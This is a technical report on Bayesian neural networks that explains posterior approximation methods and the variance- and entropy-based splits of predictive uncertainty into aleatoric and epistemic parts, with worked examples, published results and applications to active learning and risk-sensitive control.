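# Sensitivity analysis of predictive uncertainty in Bayesian neural networks

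## Bayesian neural networks and their predictive distribution

A Bayesian neural network (BNN) is a neural network with a probability distribution over its weights instead of one fixed value for each. The uncertainty in the weights makes the predictions uncertain, and each output comes with a measure of how far off it could be. Sensitivity analysis of predictive uncertainty tries to explain how the uncertainty at a given input depends on the parts of the input and on the individual weights. For example, a diagnostic model might return a very wide range for one patient because of a single unreliable blood value or because the training data contains too few similar patients. Repeating the blood test might help in the first case but not in the second.

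### From one network to many

A neural network is a function $f(x; w)$. The input $x$ is a list of numbers, such as the pixel values of an image, and $w$ is the set of weights, the adjustable numbers inside the network. Each layer forms weighted sums of the previous layer's values and passes them through a fixed nonlinear function. A common choice is the ReLU, $\max(0, a)$, which replaces negative values with zero. Ordinary training searches for a single setting of the weights, $\hat{w}$, that makes the network's outputs closely match the training examples. The trained network then returns $f(x; \hat{w})$ for any $x$. Miani (2026), in *Calibrating your confidence requires thinking of all the ways you could be wrong*, gives the example of a network trained to distinguish cats from dogs that still returns an answer for a picture of a pizza.

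The Bayesian version keeps every plausible setting of the weights, in proportion to its plausibility. It starts from a prior $p(w)$, a distribution over the weights that the modeller picks before looking at the data, usually an independent Gaussian around zero for each weight. The likelihood $p(\mathcal{D} \mid w)$ is the probability of the observed outputs in the training set $\mathcal{D}$ if the weights were $w$. For independent examples it is a product with one factor per example, and each factor is large when $f(x_i; w)$ lands close to the observed $y_i$. Bayes' rule combines the two:

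$$p(w \mid \mathcal{D}) = \frac{p(\mathcal{D} \mid w)\, p(w)}{p(\mathcal{D})}$$

The left-hand side is the posterior, the distribution over the weights given the training data. The denominator, called the evidence, normalises the posterior so that it integrates to one. *A Primer on Bayesian Neural Networks* (Arbel, Pitas and colleagues, 2023) explains that, under Gaussian noise and a Gaussian prior, the most probable $w$ minimises squared error plus a penalty on large weights, known as weight decay. Ordinary training stops at this peak of the posterior, while a BNN also uses the region around it and, ideally, the other peaks.

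Even a standard Gaussian prior, with variance 1 on every weight, deserves scrutiny because it can produce very large outputs in a deep network. Foong, Burt and colleagues (2019) report in *On the Expressiveness of Approximate Inference in Bayesian Neural Networks* that, in a network with four hidden layers of 50 units, this prior gives outputs a standard deviation of about 1,000 at the origin before training on any data. They therefore shrink the prior variance as the layers get wider.

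To predict at a new input $x^*$, a BNN averages over the posterior:

$$p(y^* \mid x^*, \mathcal{D}) = \int p(y^* \mid x^*, w)\, p(w \mid \mathcal{D})\, dw \approx \frac{1}{M}\sum_{m=1}^{M} p(y^* \mid x^*, w_m)$$

This is the predictive distribution. In practice, we estimate the right-hand side by drawing $M$ weight settings from the posterior, running each network on $x^*$, and averaging the output distributions. Suppose three sampled networks give "cat" probabilities of 0.9, 0.8 and 0.1. Their average is 0.6. Three networks that each give 0.6 have the same average but agree perfectly. The predictive distribution alone cannot distinguish these cases, so any analysis of where the uncertainty comes from has to examine the individual networks.

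### Approximating the posterior

For a real network, neither the posterior nor the average over it has a closed form. The evidence is an integral over all the weights, often millions of them, and the posterior has many peaks, or modes, because quite different weight settings fit the data about equally well. *Uncertainty in Physics and AI* (2026) divides the approximations into sampling methods, which become exact with unlimited computation, and optimisation methods, which scale better but are systematically biased because they restrict the form of the approximate posterior in advance. In practice, "the posterior" of a BNN nearly always means the output of one of these methods.

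Mean-field variational inference is the simplest of the optimisation methods to write down. It approximates the posterior by a product of independent Gaussians, $q(w) = \prod_i \mathcal{N}(w_i \mid \mu_i, \sigma_i^2)$, with a separate mean and variance for each weight. Training adjusts these means and variances to minimise the Kullback–Leibler divergence $\int q(w) \log \frac{q(w)}{p(w \mid \mathcal{D})}\,dw$, which heavily penalises $q$ for putting probability where the posterior has almost none. The approximation only doubles the number of parameters, but it discards all correlations between weights.

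Approximating the posterior with independent Gaussians can severely underestimate predictive uncertainty. Suppose two inputs always had equal values in the training data. The data then tightly constrain the sum of their weights, $a + b$, but carry almost no information about the difference, $a - b$. Let the true posterior be Gaussian, with variance 1 for each weight and correlation $-0.99$. The variance of the sum is $1 + 1 - 1.98 = 0.02$, and the variance of the difference is $1 + 1 + 1.98 = 3.98$. The best independent Gaussians have variance $1 - 0.99^2 \approx 0.02$ each, which gives about 0.04 for both the sum and the difference. The variance of the sum is therefore twice too large, which is tolerable, but the variance of the difference is 100 times too small. The difference determines the prediction at an input like $(1, -1)$, which is unlike any in the training set.

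Foong and colleagues proved a related result for ReLU networks with one hidden layer. If two inputs lie on a line through the origin, on opposite sides of it, the mean-field variance at any point on the line nearer the origin than both cannot exceed the sum of the variances at the two inputs. So if uncertainty is low at data clusters at both ends, it must also be low in the gap between them. This is because, with the first layer fixed, the output variance is a sum of convex terms, one per hidden unit. Only negative covariances between the output weights could make it higher in the middle than at both ends, and the mean-field independence assumption sets those covariances to zero. On a test problem with two clusters, a far more accurate sampler showed raised uncertainty in the gap, so the low uncertainty came from the mean-field approximation rather than the BNN itself.

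Farquhar, Smith and Gal (2020), in *Liberty or Depth*, dispute that this matters much for deep networks. The product of three weight matrices can have correlated entries even when all the individual weights are independent, so depth can restore in the function some of what the factorisation removed from the weights. A full Gaussian also needs far more parameters. For a layer of 100 × 100 weights, it has 10,000 means and about 50 million covariance entries. *Singular Bayesian Neural Networks* (2026) offers one compromise, writing each weight matrix as a product of two thin ones so that weights with shared factors correlate without a full covariance matrix. Foong and colleagues agree that two hidden layers are enough in principle to reproduce any continuous mean and variance function, but in their experiments the optimiser still tended to find solutions with too little uncertainty between clusters.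 The two papers are compatible, since a good approximation can exist without training reaching it. The argument from depth also covers only the predictions, so anyone who wants to trace uncertainty to particular weights still has a weight distribution with the correlations missing.

Monte Carlo dropout is even simpler to implement. Dropout switches off a random subset of units at each training step. Monte Carlo dropout leaves it on at prediction time, runs the same input through the network many times, and uses the spread of the outputs as the uncertainty estimate. Formally, this is also variational inference, with random on/off masks multiplying fixed weights. Gillis and Trappenberg (2026) note in *Uncertainty quantification for trustworthy deep learning* that the samples stay near one mode and that the dropout rate controls both how strongly training constrains the network and how large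 the reported uncertainty is. Tuning the rate for accuracy therefore also changes the reported uncertainty.

The Laplace approximation fits a Gaussian at the peak of a trained network's posterior. Its covariance is the inverse of the negative Hessian, the matrix of second derivatives that measures the curvature of the log-posterior there. Sharp curvature in some direction means the data determine that combination of weights well. The full matrix would keep every correlation between weights, but it is too large to use in practice. Implementations therefore keep only blocks of it or treat only the last layer, which ignores the uncertainty in all the earlier layers. Papamarkou, Skoularidou and colleagues (2024), in *Position*, make the more basic criticism that both Laplace and variational Gaussians capture only one mode and depend on how the network is parametrised, so two ways of writing the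 same function can lead to different posteriors.

To build a deep ensemble, one trains several networks, typically five, from different random starting points and averages their predictions as if the networks were posterior samples. The runs tend to end in different modes, which the Gaussian methods miss. However, each run contributes only a single point, so the ensemble omits the spread within each mode. The computation also grows in proportion to the number of networks.

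Hamiltonian Monte Carlo (HMC) is the costly reference. It treats the posterior as a landscape and simulates a particle sliding over it, with each simulated path ending in a new candidate setting of the weights. Run for long enough, it produces samples from the true posterior, correlations included. Izmailov, Vikram and colleagues (2021), in *What Are Bayesian Neural Network Posteriors Really Like?*, did this for a 20-layer image classifier on CIFAR-10, a standard set of small photographs in ten classes. They spread the work over 512 specialised processors, and each sample took about 70,000 steps, every one of them a pass over the full training set. In total the run cost as much computation as 60 million ordinary passes through the data. Nobody would deploy a model this way, but the samples allow a check on the cheaper methods:

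| Compared with HMC on CIFAR-10 | Same top class | Average gap in class probabilities |
|---|---|---|
| One HMC chain against the other two | 94.0% | 0.074 |
| Deep ensemble of 50 networks | 91.5% | 0.115 |
| Mean-field variational inference | 88.8% | 0.136 |
| One ordinary network | 85.5% | 0.190 |

The gap is half the sum of the absolute differences between the class probabilities, averaged over the test images. The deep ensemble, which many people do not count as Bayesian, comes closer to the reference than the textbook variational method does, but it has ten times the usual number of members.

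HMC is also an imperfect reference, because no finite run is guaranteed to find all the important regions of the posterior. Izmailov and colleagues compared separate chains and found that they agreed well on most predictions but had plainly not converged on the same distribution for some individual weights. HMC is therefore a much better reference for a BNN's predictions than for its individual weights.

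### Unfamiliar inputs

One hope for Bayesian neural networks is that their predictive uncertainty will rise on inputs for which they should not be making predictions. An out-of-distribution (OOD) input is improbable or impossible under the distribution $p(x)$ that produced the training data. D'Angelo and Henning (2021), in *On out-of-distribution detection with Bayesian neural networks*, use this definition but stress that no universal mathematical definition exists. Without one, they argue, there is no basis for deriving a guarantee that a detector works. Their definition also leaves open how improbable an input must be to count as OOD, and $p(x)$ is unknown in most applications.

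Most of the literature distinguishes two ways in which inputs can be out of distribution. In covariate shift, the distribution of inputs $p(x)$ differs between training and use, but the distribution of labels given an input $p(y \mid x)$ stays the same. *Out-of-Distribution Detection for Safety Assurance of AI and Autonomous Systems* (2025) gives the example of a vision model trained on daytime images and used at night. In semantic shift, new classes appear. *Dissecting Out-of-Distribution Detection and Open-Set Recognition* (2024) uses the example of a bicycle shown to a system that has no bicycle class. A classifier may still label a car correctly at night, but any label it gives the bicycle will be wrong because the correct class is not among its options.

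Papers define these terms differently. *Handling Out-of-Distribution Data* (2025) defines semantic shift as a change in the relationship between input and target, which need not involve a new class. *Generalized Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2021) classifies adversarial examples, inputs altered slightly to cause an error, as covariate shift. *COOkeD* (2025) reserves "OOD" for new classes and counts covariate-shifted inputs as in-distribution, on the grounds that a good classifier should handle them. Flagging the night-time car is a false alarm under that convention but a success under the definition by $p(x)$. The same detector scores can therefore look good or bad depending on which convention the test follows, and *Dissecting Out-of-Distribution Detection and Open-Set Recognition* criticizes the usual benchmarks for not specifying which kind of shift they are meant to capture. In this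 report, "OOD" covers both kinds, and the kind is named wherever it affects a result.

### A model with two weights

Real networks are too large to follow by hand, so a much smaller model will carry the calculations:

$$y = w_1 x_1 + w_2 x_2 + \varepsilon$$

Its weights have independent posteriors, $w_1 \sim \mathcal{N}(2,\ 0.25)$ and $w_2 \sim \mathcal{N}(-1,\ 0.01)$, where the second number is the variance. The noise $\varepsilon$ has mean zero and variance $0.5\,x_2^2$, so it grows with the size of the second input. The data have determined $w_2$ much more precisely than $w_1$, with standard deviations of 0.1 and 0.5 respectively. The network has no hidden layer or nonlinearity, and it is an easy case for the methods above because the independence that mean-field inference assumes holds by construction.

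At the input $x = (1, 2)$ the mean prediction is

$$\mathbb{E}[y] = 2 \cdot 1 + (-1) \cdot 2 = 0$$

Putting the average weights into the formula gives the right mean only because the model is linear in its weights. If the model had hidden layers, we would have to estimate the mean by averaging the outputs of many sampled networks.

The prediction of zero does not show how much $y$ might vary around it. We need to find out whether the uncertainty is noise that would remain even if we knew the weights or ignorance about the weights, which input or weight it comes from, and whether it would indicate that $(1, 2)$ was unlike everything in the training data.

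## How predictive uncertainty is split into aleatoric and epistemic parts

Aleatoric uncertainty is the part of predictive uncertainty that would remain if we knew the network's weights, and epistemic uncertainty is the part that comes from not knowing them. More training data usually reduces epistemic uncertainty but not aleatoric uncertainty, which comes from noise in the data.

*Decomposition of Uncertainty in Bayesian Deep Learning for Efficient and Risk-sensitive Learning* (Depeweg, Hernández-Lobato and colleagues, 2018) describes two ways to separate aleatoric and epistemic uncertainty in a BNN, one based on variance and the other on entropy.

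### Splitting the variance

Write $m(w) = \mathbb{E}[y \mid x, w]$ for the mean output of the network with weights $w$, and $s^2(w) = \mathrm{Var}[y \mid x, w]$ for the variance of the noise around it. For any fixed $w$, the mean of $y^2$ is $s^2(w) + m(w)^2$. Averaging this over the posterior and subtracting the square of the overall mean gives the predictive variance:

$$\mathrm{Var}[y \mid x] = \mathbb{E}_w[s^2(w)] + \mathbb{E}_w[m(w)^2] - \big(\mathbb{E}_w[m(w)]\big)^2$$

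The last two terms are just the variance of $m(w)$ over the posterior, so

$$\mathrm{Var}[y \mid x] = \underbrace{\mathrm{Var}_w\big(\mathbb{E}[y \mid x, w]\big)}_{\text{epistemic}} + \underbrace{\mathbb{E}_w\big[\mathrm{Var}[y \mid x, w]\big]}_{\text{aleatoric}}$$

This identity, the law of total variance, holds for any posterior with finite variances. It also holds for a poor approximation to the posterior, but the total variance it splits is then wrong.

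In the two-weight model at $(1, 2)$, the mean output is $m(w) = w_1 + 2w_2$. Its variance over the weights, the epistemic part, is $1^2 \cdot 0.25 + 2^2 \cdot 0.01 = 0.25 + 0.04 = 0.29$. The noise variance is $0.5 \cdot 2^2 = 2.0$ for all weights, so its average, the aleatoric part, is also 2.0. The total is 2.29, of which 87% is noise, and even unlimited data could remove only the 0.29. At $(2, 0)$ the noise variance is zero and the epistemic part is $2^2 \cdot 0.25 = 1.0$. This total is less than half the total at $(1, 2)$, but more data could remove all of it.

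Variances have squared units, so Depeweg and colleagues sometimes take their square roots. At $(1, 2)$ the square roots are 0.54 for the epistemic part, 1.41 for the aleatoric part and 1.51 for the total. The first two do not sum to the third, so the percentage of uncertainty that is epistemic has to be calculated from the variances.

### Splitting the entropy

A class label such as "cat" has no variance unless we code it as a number, so we usually measure uncertainty in classification with entropy. The entropy of a probability vector $p$, in bits, is $H(p) = -\sum_k p_k \log_2 p_k$. It is zero when one class is certain, and for two classes it reaches its maximum of 1 bit when both are equally likely.

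The total uncertainty is the entropy of the averaged predictive distribution. The aleatoric part is the average entropy of the individual networks' distributions, and the epistemic part is what is left over:

$$H[y \mid x] = \underbrace{\mathbb{E}_w\big[H[y \mid x, w]\big]}_{\text{aleatoric}} + \underbrace{I(y; w \mid x)}_{\text{epistemic}}$$

The remaining term, $I(y; w \mid x)$, is the mutual information between the label and the weights. It cannot be negative because entropy is concave, which means that the entropy of a mixture is at least the average entropy of its components.

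It isn't obvious that this difference should measure ignorance about the weights. Depeweg, Hernández-Lobato and colleagues (2017), in *Uncertainty Decomposition in Bayesian Neural Networks with Latent Variables*, derive it from the value of a new observation. Suppose we could observe $y$ at the input $x$ and update the posterior. The expected fall in the entropy of the posterior would be

$$H[w \mid \mathcal{D}] - \mathbb{E}_{y}\big[H[w \mid \mathcal{D} \cup \{(x, y)\}]\big] = I(w; y \mid x) = H[y \mid x] - \mathbb{E}_w\big[H[y \mid x, w]\big]$$

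The second equality holds because mutual information is symmetric, so learning the label reduces uncertainty about the weights by as much, on average, as learning the weights reduces uncertainty about the label. The right-hand side is practical to compute because it requires only the entropies of outputs, whereas the left-hand side requires the entropy of a distribution over perhaps millions of weights, updated for every possible $y$.

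Suppose two sampled networks both give 50/50 for two classes. Their average has an entropy of 1 bit, as does each network, so all the uncertainty is aleatoric. If one network gives 99/1 and the other 1/99, the average is again 50/50 with 1 bit of entropy. But each network alone has an entropy of only $-0.99 \log_2 0.99 - 0.01 \log_2 0.01 \approx 0.08$ bits, which leaves 0.92 bits of mutual information. The same calculation separates the two sets of cat classifiers that had the same average of 0.6:

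| Probability of the first class in each network | Total (bits) | Aleatoric | Epistemic |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5, 0.5 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0 |
| 0.99, 0.01 | 1.00 | 0.08 | 0.92 |
| 0.6, 0.6, 0.6 | 0.97 | 0.97 | 0 |
| 0.9, 0.8, 0.1 | 0.97 | 0.55 | 0.42 |

### A network that outputs its own noise level

Both splits need a model of the noise. A classifier already has one, since each network outputs class probabilities. A regression network usually outputs a single number, so a noise model has to be added, and the simplest is a constant variance. A constant variance describes the two-weight model poorly because that model's noise grows with $x_2$.

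Kendall and Gal (2017), in *What Uncertainties Do We Need in Bayesian Deep Learning for Computer Vision?*, give the network a second output, so that it returns both a mean $\hat{y}$ and a variance $\hat{\sigma}^2$ for every input. With Gaussian noise, the loss for one training example is

$$\frac{(y - \hat{y})^2}{2\hat{\sigma}^2} + \frac{1}{2}\log \hat{\sigma}^2$$

The training examples don't need noise labels, because the loss is lowest when the predicted variance matches the typical squared error. For an error of 3, the loss is 4.5 with a predicted variance of 1, but only $0.5 + 1.1 = 1.6$ with a variance of 9. The logarithmic term in the loss keeps the network from predicting a huge variance everywhere. In practice the network outputs $\log \hat{\sigma}^2$, which can take any value and avoids division by zero. For classification, Kendall and Gal add Gaussian noise of learned size to the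 scores that the network turns into probabilities.

A large predicted variance also reduces an example's influence on the predicted mean. This helps with bad labels, but it can also keep the network from improving in regions it has not fitted yet. Gillis and Trappenberg describe this problem and point to reweighted losses that correct it. According to *Uncertainty Quantification for Regression using Proper Scoring Rules* (2025), variance outputs remain a standard tool for regression, alongside dropout and ensembles.

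Kendall and Gal combined the variance output with Monte Carlo dropout and tested whether the two terms respond to data as they should. They trained networks to estimate depth from a single image, using a quarter, half or all of a dataset called Make3D. They then tested them on Make3D and on NYUv2, a separate dataset of indoor scenes:

| Training data | Test data | Aleatoric variance | Epistemic variance |
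|---|---|---|---|
| Quarter of Make3D | Make3D | 0.506 | 7.73 |
| Half of Make3D | Make3D | 0.521 | 4.38 |
| All of Make3D | Make3D | 0.485 | 2.78 |
| Quarter of Make3D | NYUv2 | 0.388 | 15.0 |
| All of Make3D | NYUv2 | 0.461 | 4.87 |

The epistemic term fell with more data and rose on the unfamiliar scenes, while the aleatoric term hardly changed. Kendall and Gal conclude that aleatoric uncertainty does not increase on data unlike the training set. Their other experiment supports this less well. When a network trained to label the parts of road scenes was tested on indoor scenes, its epistemic term rose about ninefold, but its aleatoric entropy also more than doubled, from 0.111 to 0.264.

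They also found that a model with only a variance output and a model with only dropout ranked pixels by confidence in very similar ways. They suggest that when a model has only one of the two terms, that term partly makes up for the missing one. The variance output of an ordinary network should therefore not be read as a measure of data noise alone.

### Noise as a hidden input

A Gaussian predictive distribution has only one peak, so it cannot represent outcomes that fall into separate clusters. For example, if $y$ is $10 \sin x$ or $10 \cos x$ with equal probability, plus noise of variance 1, the outcomes at $x = 0$ cluster around 0 and 10. The best-fitting Gaussian has mean 5 and standard deviation 5.1, so its density is highest at 5, although outcomes near 5 almost never occur.

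A BNN with latent variables can represent this case. A latent variable $z$ is an unobserved random input, drawn from a Gaussian and passed to the network along with $x$:

$$y = f(x, z; w) + \varepsilon$$

Here $\varepsilon$ is noise of constant size. The network could learn to follow the sine curve when $z$ is positive and the cosine curve when it is negative. Depeweg (2019), in *Modeling Epistemic and Aleatoric Uncertainty with Bayesian Neural Networks and Latent Variables*, explains why Gaussian inputs are enough. The Gaussian's cumulative distribution function turns $z$ into a uniform number between 0 and 1, and the quantile function of any other distribution turns that number into a draw from it. A flexible enough network can learn both steps. For example, if the noise in the two-weight model is Gaussian, it can be written as $x_2 z / \sqrt{2}$, where $z$ has variance 1.

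Each training example has its own $z_n$, and the method infers a joint posterior over these and the weights. A new input has no observed $y$ from which to infer $z$, so the method samples $z$ from its prior to make predictions.

Because of this flexibility, the same scatter in the data can be explained by $z$ or by uncertainty about $w$, and the approximation method affects how the model divides it between them. In their 2018 paper, Depeweg and colleagues fitted the posterior by minimising an α-divergence, one of a family of measures of mismatch between two distributions. With $\alpha = 1$, the split looked similar to the one from a long Hamiltonian Monte Carlo run. As $\alpha$ approached 0, which corresponds to ordinary variational inference, the model attributed the uncertainty to $z$ and the epistemic term vanished. A near-zero epistemic term from such a model may therefore reflect the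 fitting method more than the amount of data.

### Estimating the two terms

With a latent variable, the variance split requires two nested rounds of sampling. Depeweg, Hernández-Lobato and colleagues (2017), in *Sensitivity Analysis for Predictive Uncertainty in Bayesian Neural Networks*, use the following procedure for each input $x$:

1. Draw $N_w$ settings of the weights, $w_1, \dots, w_{N_w}$, from the approximate posterior.
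2. For each $w_i$, hold the weights fixed, draw $N_z$ values of $z$ and compute the outputs $y_{ij} = f(x, z_{ij}; w_i)$.
3. Within each network, compute the average $m_i$ and the variance $s_i^2$ of its $N_z$ outputs.
4. Across the networks, take the variance of the $m_i$ as the epistemic term and the average of the $s_i^2$ as the aleatoric term.

If the model also has constant noise $\varepsilon$, the variance of $\varepsilon$ belongs in the aleatoric term. The weights must stay fixed in step 2, because drawing new weights for every $z$ would give only the total uncertainty.

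They used $N_w = N_z = 200$, or 40,000 passes through the network per input. Using fewer inner draws reduces computation but leaves more noise in each $m_i$. On average, this noise adds the aleatoric variance divided by $N_z$ to the epistemic estimate. At $(1, 2)$, 200 inner draws give about $0.29 + 2.0/200 = 0.30$, which is accurate enough, but 10 draws give 0.49. Subtracting the average $s_i^2$ divided by $N_z$ corrects the error.

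If the network also outputs a variance, the inner round is unnecessary. Each sampled network returns its own $\hat{y}_t$ and $\hat{\sigma}_t^2$, so the epistemic term is the variance of the $\hat{y}_t$ and the aleatoric term is the average of the $\hat{\sigma}_t^2$. The repeated passes still slow prediction, often by a factor of 50 with the 50 dropout samples that Kendall and Gal used. The variance output added almost no time.

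For classification, the entropy split needs only the class probabilities from each network. Regression is harder because the entropy of a mixture of Gaussians has no simple formula. For their latent-variable model, Depeweg and colleagues estimated entropies from the distances between neighbouring samples, using 500 draws of the weights and 500 of $z$. They warn that entropy is difficult to estimate when the output has many dimensions.

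### When variance and entropy disagree

The variance split also works for classification if we code a class as 1 when it occurs and 0 when it does not. Sale, Hofman and colleagues (2023), in *Second-Order Uncertainty Quantification*, do this for each class separately. If $\theta$ is the probability of a class under a randomly drawn network, then

$$\mathrm{Var}[y] = \underbrace{\mathbb{E}[\theta(1-\theta)]}_{\text{aleatoric}} + \underbrace{\mathrm{Var}[\theta]}_{\text{epistemic}}$$

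For the networks that gave 99/1 and 1/99, the variance split is about 0.01 aleatoric and 0.24 epistemic, in line with the entropies. The variance and entropy versions can still rank inputs in opposite orders. Suppose two networks assign a class the probabilities 0.35 and 0.65 at input A, and 0.01 and 0.21 at input B. The epistemic variance is higher at A (0.0225, against 0.0100 at B), but the mutual information is higher at B (0.089 bits, against 0.066 at A).

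This happens because the two measures correspond to different losses. Sale and colleagues point out that epistemic variance is the expected reduction in squared error from learning the true $\theta$, while mutual information is the expected reduction in log-loss, the negative logarithm of the probability given to the correct class. Log-loss heavily penalises a forecast of 1% for something that happens 21% of the time. *Subjective Risk Decomposition* (2026) describes the same difference geometrically, noting that shifting all the probabilities by the same amount preserves distances under the variance measure but not under mutual information.

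Sale and colleagues consider this an advantage of variance, because a shift that leaves the spread of $\theta$ unchanged should not alter how much we know about $\theta$. That is reasonable if epistemic uncertainty means spread, but less so if a small probability represents a rare and harmful event. When they rejected the most uncertain images from two standard datasets, the choice of measure made little difference to accuracy on the rest.

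Regression has a second source of disagreement, which the two-weight model shows if its noise is Gaussian. The mutual information is then $\frac{1}{2}\log_2(\text{total variance} / \text{aleatoric variance})$:

| Input | Epistemic variance | Aleatoric variance | Mutual information (bits) |
|---|---|---|---|
| $(1, 2)$ | 0.29 | 2.0 | 0.10 |
| $(1, 1)$ | 0.26 | 0.5 | 0.30 |

The epistemic variance is slightly higher at $(1, 2)$, but the mutual information is three times higher at $(1, 1)$. The networks disagree about equally at both inputs, but an observation at $(1, 1)$ would be much less noisy and so would reveal more about the weights. The epistemic variance is the better measure of how far off the mean prediction may be, and the mutual information is better for choosing where to collect data.

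The mutual information is infinite at $(2, 0)$, where the noise is zero. *On Information-Theoretic Measures of Predictive Uncertainty* (2024) lists this kind of unboundedness as a drawback of entropy in regression, where the entropy of a Gaussian can range from minus to plus infinity.

### Dividing the epistemic term among classes

Mutual information is a single number, which cannot tell a doctor whether the networks disagree about a harmless condition or a dangerous one. Toure and Stephens (2026), in *Not Just How Much, But Where*, approximate it by a sum with one term per class:

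$$C_k = \frac{\mathrm{Var}[p_k]}{2\mu_k}, \qquad \sum_k C_k \approx I(y; w \mid x)$$

Here $p_k$ is the probability of class $k$ under a sampled network, $\mu_k$ is its average over the networks, and the sum is in natural-log units. The formula comes from a second-order expansion of the entropy around the average prediction. Dividing by $\mu_k$ matters for rare classes because the variance of a probability with mean 0.01 cannot exceed 0.0099, however much the networks' predictions differ.

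Toure and Stephens tested the scores on photographs of the retina, where a program passes its most uncertain cases to a doctor. They measured how often the program missed serious disease in the cases it kept, and summarised the results over all possible numbers of referrals. Ranking cases by the largest $C_k$ among the serious grades gave 0.285 (lower is better), against 0.436 for mutual information and 0.650 for the summed variances of those grades. The advantage over mutual information almost disappeared when they used Monte Carlo dropout instead of their variational posterior (0.419 against 0.425).

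The approximation also becomes less accurate when networks disagree strongly. For the 99/1 and 1/99 pair, the terms add up to 0.69 bits, a quarter below the exact 0.92. Toure and Stephens propose a warning based on the skewness of the sampled probabilities, but the skewness is zero here because the disagreement is symmetric.

### Choosing data and controlling risk

Active learning means choosing which new examples to label so that a model improves as quickly as possible. Choosing them by total uncertainty works poorly when the noise varies, because it favors inputs where the outcome is random and another label adds little information. Depeweg and colleagues compared total uncertainty with mutual information on three small problems: one with noise that varied with the input, the sine-or-cosine problem, and a simulation of a canoeist paddling near a waterfall, who returns to the start after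 going over the edge.

In each of 150 rounds, the method chose five inputs from 50 random candidates, added their outcomes to the training data and retrained the network from scratch. The table gives the average log-probability of held-out outcomes at the end, over five repetitions, with higher values better:

| Problem | Chosen by mutual information | Chosen by total entropy |
|---|---|---|
| Varying noise | −1.79 ± 0.03 | −1.92 ± 0.03 |
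| Sine or cosine | −2.04 ± 0.01 | −2.06 ± 0.02 |
| Canoeist | 1.18 ± 0.16 | 0.57 ± 0.20 |

Splitting the uncertainty helped on two of the three problems. On those two, according to Depeweg, selecting data by total entropy barely improved the model over the 150 rounds because it concentrated on the noisy regions. The split made almost no difference on the sine-or-cosine problem, where total and epistemic uncertainty rose in the same places. Mutual information also depends on more than the amount of nearby data. In the canoeist problem, it was highest near the waterfall, where the outcomes are hardest to learn, although the data were scarcest elsewhere.

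The second application was control from recorded data, where trying out actions on the real machine could damage it. Depeweg and colleagues trained a BNN to simulate the machine and then searched for a policy, a rule for choosing actions, with low simulated cost. Such a search can exploit errors in the simulation. They therefore added a penalty for both kinds of uncertainty in the cost $c_t$ at each step:

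$$J = \mathbb{E}\Big[\sum_t c_t\Big] + \sum_t \sqrt{\beta^2\, \mathrm{Var}_w\big(\mathbb{E}[c_t \mid w]\big) + \gamma^2\, \mathbb{E}_w\big[\mathrm{Var}[c_t \mid w]\big]}$$

The user sets $\beta$ to penalise epistemic risk and $\gamma$ to penalise noise. If the true weights were a draw from the posterior, the epistemic term would equal the expected squared difference between the real average cost and the simulated one.

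On a benchmark that imitates industrial machinery, with 30,000 recorded transitions, the policy that ignored risk had a high real cost and a large gap between simulation and reality. In one example, the gap opened after about 20 steps. Penalising only epistemic risk gave the best trade-off between cost and gap, and adding a noise penalty made it worse. In a wind turbine simulator, the best policies had a strong noise penalty, $\gamma = 7.5$, which Depeweg and colleagues attributed to the effect of turbulence on the average cost. They found these settings by running the policies in the simulators that stood in for the real machines. An operator with only recorded data would have to choose $\beta$ and $\gamma$ some other way.

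## Whether the two parts measure what their names say

Kendall and Gal described epistemic uncertainty as the part that enough data can explain away, and most of the later literature follows them. In practice, people compute it as disagreement between networks. The two often go together, as in Kendall and Gal's depth experiment, where the disagreement fell as the training set grew. They differ when the available data cannot resolve the disagreement, or when the networks make the same wrong prediction.

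### When more data does not help

Young (2026), in *Epistemic Uncertainty Is Not the Reducible Kind*, constructs a problem in which the usual measure and the usual definition contradict each other. The input $x$ is either 0 or 1, and a hidden bit $J$ is 0 or 1 with equal probability. At $x = 0$ the label is a fair coin flip independent of $J$. At $x = 1$ the label equals $J$. Every training example has $x = 0$, and the task is to predict the label $y^*$ at $x = 1$.

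A training set of coin flips carries no information about $J$, whatever its size, so the posterior for $J$ stays at 50/50. The label at $x = 1$ therefore has an entropy of $\log 2$, or 1 bit. If we knew $J$, we would know the label, so the aleatoric term is zero. That leaves

$$I(J; y^* \mid \mathcal{D}_n) = \log 2 \quad \text{for every } n,$$

but a single observation at $x = 1$ reveals $J$ and removes all of it. According to the mutual information, this uncertainty is entirely epistemic. According to the definition, it isn't epistemic at all, because no amount of training data reduces it. It can't be aleatoric either, since nothing remains once we know $J$. Young concludes that no classification of uncertainty can satisfy both the measure and the definition.

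The same can happen in a BNN, where the weights play the role of the hidden bit. In the earlier linear model, the two inputs always had equal values in the training data. If the weights $a$ and $b$ have independent priors with variance 1, the epistemic variance at $(1, -1)$, which is the variance of $a - b$, stays at 2 however many such examples we add. One observation at $(1, -1)$ with noise variance 0.5 reduces it to $1/(1/2 + 1/0.5) = 0.4$.

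Young also considers a case that may seem less artificial, in which a small fraction $\eta$ of the training inputs are at $x = 1$ rather than none. The expected mutual information is then $(1 - \eta)^n$ bits, which is the probability that none of the $n$ examples was at 1. With $\eta = 0.001$, 0.61 bits remain after 500 examples and 0.007 after 5,000. The usual definition is technically correct again, but the amount of data needed grows in proportion to $1/\eta$, so with a fixed number of examples the problem is much the same.

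Adding noise does not fix the definition either. If the label at $x = 1$ matches $J$ only 90% of the time, the uncertainty there is 0.47 bits aleatoric and 0.53 bits epistemic. More examples at $x = 0$ leave both numbers unchanged. One observation at $x = 1$ reduces the expected epistemic term to 0.21 bits, and a second reduces it to 0.12 bits.

Young therefore replaces the two categories with three:

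- Aleatoric uncertainty remains even when we know $J$.
- Sample-reducible epistemic uncertainty falls with more examples from the training distribution.
- Mechanism-reducible epistemic uncertainty falls only if we collect data in a different way.

Suppose a hospital trains a diagnostic model on adults and then uses it on a child. The model's networks may disagree about the child in a way that another 10,000 adult records would not resolve. The hospital can't tell from a single number for epistemic uncertainty whether it needs more adult records or records from children.

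Data from the training distribution can even increase the epistemic term. Young proves that the expected reduction from a new observation $Z$ is

$$I(J; Z \mid \mathcal{D}_n) - I(J; Z \mid y^*, \mathcal{D}_n)$$

The term on the left is how much we learn about $J$ from $Z$. The term subtracted from it is how much we would learn about $J$ from $Z$ if we already knew $y^*$. If we learn nothing about $J$ from $Z$ alone, the difference is zero or negative. For example, let $J$ and $y^*$ be independent fair bits, and let $Z$ be 1 when they differ and 0 when they match. Before we see $Z$, knowing $J$ would not help us predict $y^*$, so the full bit of uncertainty about $y^*$ is aleatoric. After we see $Z$, the total uncertainty is still one bit, but all of it is epistemic because knowing $J$ would now determine $y^*$.

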